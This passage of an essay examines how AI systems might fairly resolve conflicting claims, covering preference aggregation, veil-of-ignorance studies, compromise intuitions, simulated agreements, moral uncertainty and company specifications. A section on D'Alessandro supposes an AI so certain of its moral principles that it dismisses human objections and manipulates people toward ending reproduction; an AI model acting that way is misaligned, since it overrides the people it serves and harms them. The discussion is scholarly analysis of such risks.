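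A second reply is that principles conflict too. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle as a voter, so training a model to be both helpful and harmless means combining two rankings of its answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on judgements of harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

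They reduced this to 13% by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer and judging the answer by the bottom of its range. An answer that did well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness then scored poorly. The reward model's accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%. The method resembles maximin, applied to principles instead of people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating people's combined preferences as the standard that makes a procedure's results right, but they don't object to every use of aggregation as a procedure. They suggest that giving extra weight to the people a model might harm could be a good procedure, partly because those people often know more about the harm. A developer who accepts their objection can still train on pooled labels, but has to defend the way of pooling by its effects on people or by principles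 those people could accept.

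## Justifying the choices that equal worth leaves open

Suppose a hospital's software gives the treatment in the running case to the better-off person, and the worse-off person asks why. Equal worth alone does not justify the choice, because it is also consistent with rules that would have helped her. Every argument for a single correct rule also relies on a premise she can reject. Several writers on AI have therefore looked for a reason she could accept even if she thinks the rule is mistaken.

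### Fair procedures

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks designers should look for principles that people could fairly agree on rather than try to build the true moral theory into machines. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so even a designer who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone. Building it into a powerful system would impose it on those who disagreed.

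*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. It argues that two common goals for AI systems, following people's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. For example, software that helps one patient in the running case is less helpful to the other. The paper also argues that supporters of these goals overlook the need to justify a system to the people it affects. It proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly considers the claims of users, developers and society, and favours principles that people have deliberated about and actively endorsed.

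A fair process also needs rules, and people can disagree about those. The introduction to Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020) points out that any procedure brings moral assumptions. Suppose 100 people vote on the hospital's rule. Sixty want to help whoever would gain most, and forty want to help the worse off. With one vote each, the sixty win. But if each of the forty has twice as much at stake and we weight votes by stakes, the forty win by 80 to 60. Both procedures are anonymous, since two people who swapped stakes would swap voting power.

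*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* proposes that a procedure apply Broome's proportional rule when people disagree about values and also have claims of different strengths. In the hospital's vote, however, people disagree about how much being worse off strengthens a claim. We would have to settle that question, which the vote was meant to decide, before we could weight their votes.

Returning to procedure is still useful, because people often accept the result of an election they lost. Kirby's Equal Authority gives a reason for equal votes that equal worth does not. A designer who relies on a vote replaces a premise about distribution with one about authority, which more people may accept. But current training methods do not involve such a vote. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about crowdsourcing,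 human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles. They argue that none of the three provides enough evidence that a model's answers to disputed moral questions are right, or gives those answers enough political legitimacy.

### Choices behind a veil of ignorance

Gabriel has suggested choosing principles for AI from behind a veil of ignorance. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how people would choose, using five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined three bots in a group that harvested trees with an AI assistant. Some positions in the group gave much larger harvests than others.

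Participants chose between two principles for the assistant: collecting trees for the most disadvantaged players, or collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who were already doing well. In half of the conditions, participants chose behind the veil, before learning their own position. The other participants knew their position when they chose.

The odds ratios in the table compare people behind the veil with people who knew their position, in terms of their odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. If half of those who knew their position chose to help, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did.

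| Study | Participants | What changed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger group of participants | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Harvesting in a real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

After the task, participants moved to a new position and said whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by that, only 29% of those who had first chosen behind the veil and 33% of the others kept their choice.

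Harsanyi and Rawls expected the veil to affect choices by making people uncertain about their own position. But in the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. This suggests that participants already had a view about fair distribution. However, they explained their choices afterwards, so some may have mentioned fairness because they had picked the option that sounded fairer.

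The fifth study strengthens that doubt. Participants could still see bar charts of the outcomes, but the veil had no clear effect without the words "most disadvantaged". The study was small, so it does not show that the effect disappears. The experiment also offered only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues call the first one prioritarian, but it is closer to maximin, because it always helped the disadvantaged players, however much more others would have gained. Participants could not choose a principle that would help the worse-off person by 10 units rather than the better-off person by 20, but would help the better-off person if the worse-off person stood to gain only 1.

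People's answers also depend on the kind of choice they are asked about. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing care for newborn babies, the overwhelming majority of respondents would send a lifeboat to save five people rather than one. A designer who appeals to public opinion therefore has to ask people about the choice the system will actually make. The designer also has to decide how to use the answers. The US lung committee, for example, treated the public's comparisons as a guide and set the weights itself.

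### Which compromise people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people which of three health proposals was "the best compromise" among three equally large groups. In one scenario, each proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by the following dollar amounts.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
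| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the savings favours the second proposal, and multiplying them, as the Nash product does, favours the third. For each of four ways of presenting the numbers, Moore and colleagues collected 216 answers to scenarios in which the two methods disagreed. When people saw only text, 116 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. Random guessing would have matched each method about 72 times.

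The product also did better than maximin and a formula that subtracts a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. The preference is clear, at least among the American adults who took part. But asking for a "compromise" probably encouraged people to choose a proposal that every group could accept. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal was morally best.

Moore and colleagues call the Nash product contractualist because it comes from theories of bargaining. It ranks options exactly as the Atkinson formula does when e is 1. But the study applied it to what each group would gain, and participants did not know how well off the groups were to begin with. The results therefore show that people like to spread gains widely, but not how much priority they would give to a group that started out worse off, which is what we need to know in the running case.

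### Agreements that software simulates

An AI system cannot hold a survey before every decision, so some researchers want it to estimate what people would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the agreement that rational people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Since nobody can work out that agreement in most real cases, the AI would choose among approximations that take less effort. It could follow a rule that people had settled on earlier, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation. In important new cases, it could bring the real people together.

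In one version of the proposal, the best agreement is the one with the largest product of gains. Each gain is measured from what the person would have without an agreement. The AI then picks the method with the highest value of

expected product of gains − cost of using the method

Suppose a simple rule would produce an expected product of 40, with a penalty of 1 for using it, and a simulated negotiation would produce 50, with a penalty of 15. The AI should use the rule, which scores 39 against 35. But if we express one person's gains in units a tenth as large, the products become 400 and 500, and the negotiation scores higher, 485 against 399, though nothing about the people has changed. The product alone ranks agreements the same way whatever units we use for each person, but subtracting a penalty from it removes that advantage.

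The starting point for measuring gains matters even more. Suppose two people can share 100 units but get nothing if they fail to agree. An equal split gives the largest product of gains. If one of them could get 40 units without an agreement, the largest product comes from giving that person 70 and the other 30. That split is a sensible forecast of how two people might bargain, but a poor reason to give the second person less. In the running case, the product of gains is zero whoever gets the treatment, because the other person gains nothing. If the AI may use a lottery, a fair coin toss gives the largest product of expected gains, which are 5 and 10. Multiplying people's final levels would instead favour the worse-off person.

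Levine and colleagues acknowledge that other goals are possible, including finding principles nobody could reasonably reject. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation. That would reduce the influence of bargaining power, but the AI would need an account of what impartial people would conclude, and utilitarians, prioritarians and contractualists disagree about that.

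A simulated agreement can also hide such disagreement. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may produce polished statements of agreement when people still disagree, or use abstractions to avoid deciding whose interests must give way. The worse-off person could fairly object that she never agreed and that the software only predicted she would.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* offers some evidence about how such negotiations go. In 600 simulated debates, two AI agents argued for three rounds about how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One agent had a moral theory to follow, while the other had either no theory or instructions to favour certain demographic groups.

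The agents did not reliably promote the theories they were given. On a utilitarian measure, which multiplied each patient's chance of survival by the share of their needs met, the utilitarian agent averaged 5.17 and the prioritarian agent 5.54. These figures need caution because they seem too high. The researchers drew survival chances evenly between 0 and 1, so the total for eight patients should average about 4 even if the agents met every need.

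An agent following Rawls met at least 67% of the worst-served patient's needs, on average, when it faced the agent with no assigned theory. The figure fell to 59% against the biased agent, whose final proposal scored only 6%. The researchers see the debate as a way of moderating bias, but a negotiator that makes concessions to a party who wants to deny people care because of their race is not moving towards a fairer agreement. A designer would first have to decide which demands should be allowed in the negotiation.

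### Hedging between moral theories

A designer who cannot decide which moral theory is right might give some weight to several. One method is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option, the designer takes the strength of the reasons for it according to each theory, multiplies that by their confidence in the theory, and adds up the results. They then choose the option with the highest total.

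Suppose a designer is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in prioritarianism with e at 1. In the running case, helping the better-off person scores 10 units of wellbeing higher under utilitarianism, while helping the worse-off person scores about 0.154 higher on the prioritarian logarithmic scale. We cannot yet compare 10 with 0.154, because the prioritarian formula would give the same rankings if we multiplied all its scores by a hundred.

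One way to connect the scales is to choose a level of wellbeing at which both theories value a small benefit equally. The table shows the results for three such levels.

| Level at which the theories agree | Expected advantage of helping him | Expected advantage of helping her | Who gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1.2 | The better-off person |
| 70 | 6 | 4.3 | The better-off person |
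| 100 | 6 | 6.2 | The worse-off person |

The answer changes when the level reaches about 97. Neither theory determines which level to use, and neither does equal worth. We could instead give both theories the same total influence over each decision, but this assumes that every decision matters as much under one theory as under the other.

Moore and colleagues also mention the problem of fanaticism, in which an extreme theory dominates even though hardly anyone believes it. If the designer gave a 1% chance to a theory on which the worse-off person's claim was a million times as important as any other, that theory would decide the case.

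The moral parliament avoids comparing theories' scales. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it, and the delegates vote or bargain. In a simple vote, the utilitarians' 60 delegates would beat the prioritarians' 40 every time. To give the minority some influence, we can let a lottery weighted 60 to 40 decide which theory prevails if the delegates fail to agree.

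Suppose the parliament has to decide both the running case and where Ann and Ben's family will live. In the suburb, Ann would be at a level of 70 and Ben at 30. In the city, she would be at 60 and he would be at 39. Utilitarians care much more about the running case, where the totals differ by 10 units, than about the family, where they differ by only 1. The delegates could agree to help the better-off person in the running case and move the family to the city for Ben's sake.

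| | Utilitarian gain | Prioritarian gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery over both cases | 6.6 | 0.105 |
| The deal | 10 | 0.108 |

Both sides do better with the deal by their own standards, and nobody had to compare the two scales. This is an advantage, but the result depends on what happens if bargaining fails and on which cases the delegates can trade. If the prioritarians had 45 delegates, the lottery would be worth 0.118 to them and they would refuse the deal.

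Both methods also start from the designer's confidence in each theory. Telling the worse-off person that the designer was 60% sure of utilitarianism explains the decision, but she may wonder why the designer's opinions should settle it. The designer could use the public's opinions to set the number of delegates instead, but would then have to choose a fair procedure again.

### Rules that may be unsafe

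A designer might reject a rule because it would be dangerous in a powerful AI, even if the rule treats people as equals. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI guided by a respectable moral theory can still threaten humanity. He thinks safety should come first when the risk is great enough, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction.

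His clearest example is a view like Taurek's, which holds that one person's death is no less bad than the deaths of a million. An AI that held this view might toss a coin between saving a few people and saving everyone. A lottery weighted by numbers would be little better, because an AI choosing between preventing human extinction and preventing the loss of half the population would still leave a one-in-three chance of extinction. Limited aggregation avoids this particular problem, since it lets deaths add up.

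D'Alessandro's case against contractualism starts from some philosophers' argument that having children is wrong because it exposes them to serious harm without their consent. A contractualist AI that accepted this argument might try to persuade people to stop having children, or do something worse. Contractualism rules out principles that people could reasonably reject, but an AI that was certain of its principles might dismiss human objections to extinction as unreasonable.

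This danger seems to depend more on the AI's certainty than on contractualism. D'Alessandro recognises that a utilitarian AI could also be dangerous if it was certain that killing people would maximise expected wellbeing. Moral uncertainty might help, but maximising expected choiceworthiness could make things worse if the AI gave even a little credence to a theory on which every birth was a terrible wrong. A moral parliament would limit that theory's influence by giving it only a few delegates.

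Adding a ban on dangerous acts is also difficult. Almost anything an AI does has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any such risk would leave it unable to act. If the ban covered only risks above a certain threshold, the AI might still have to choose between two forbidden acts. The designer would need a way to rank those acts, and the ranking would again depend on whether the number of people harmed matters.

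### What AI companies have written down

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, relies mostly on judgement, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. When an action might harm people, the model should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. The constitution doesn't specify how much weight to give numbers or vulnerability. It also recommends acting in ways that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, and mentions the veil of ignorance as a useful idea.

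OpenAI's Model Spec deals with conflicting instructions mainly through a chain of command, in which the company's rules come before developers' instructions, which come before users'. This ranks each party's authority over the model, not the importance of its interests. Under the 2025 version, the model should also reason consistently across demographic details irrelevant to a request, which is close to anonymity.

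Neither document determines who should get the treatment in the running case. That may be sensible for a general-purpose assistant, since a hospital and a charity may have good reasons to use different rules. But a hospital that lets such an assistant rank its patients cannot cite the company's document as its reason for choosing one patient over another. It has to choose a rule and be ready to defend it to the patient who goes untreated.
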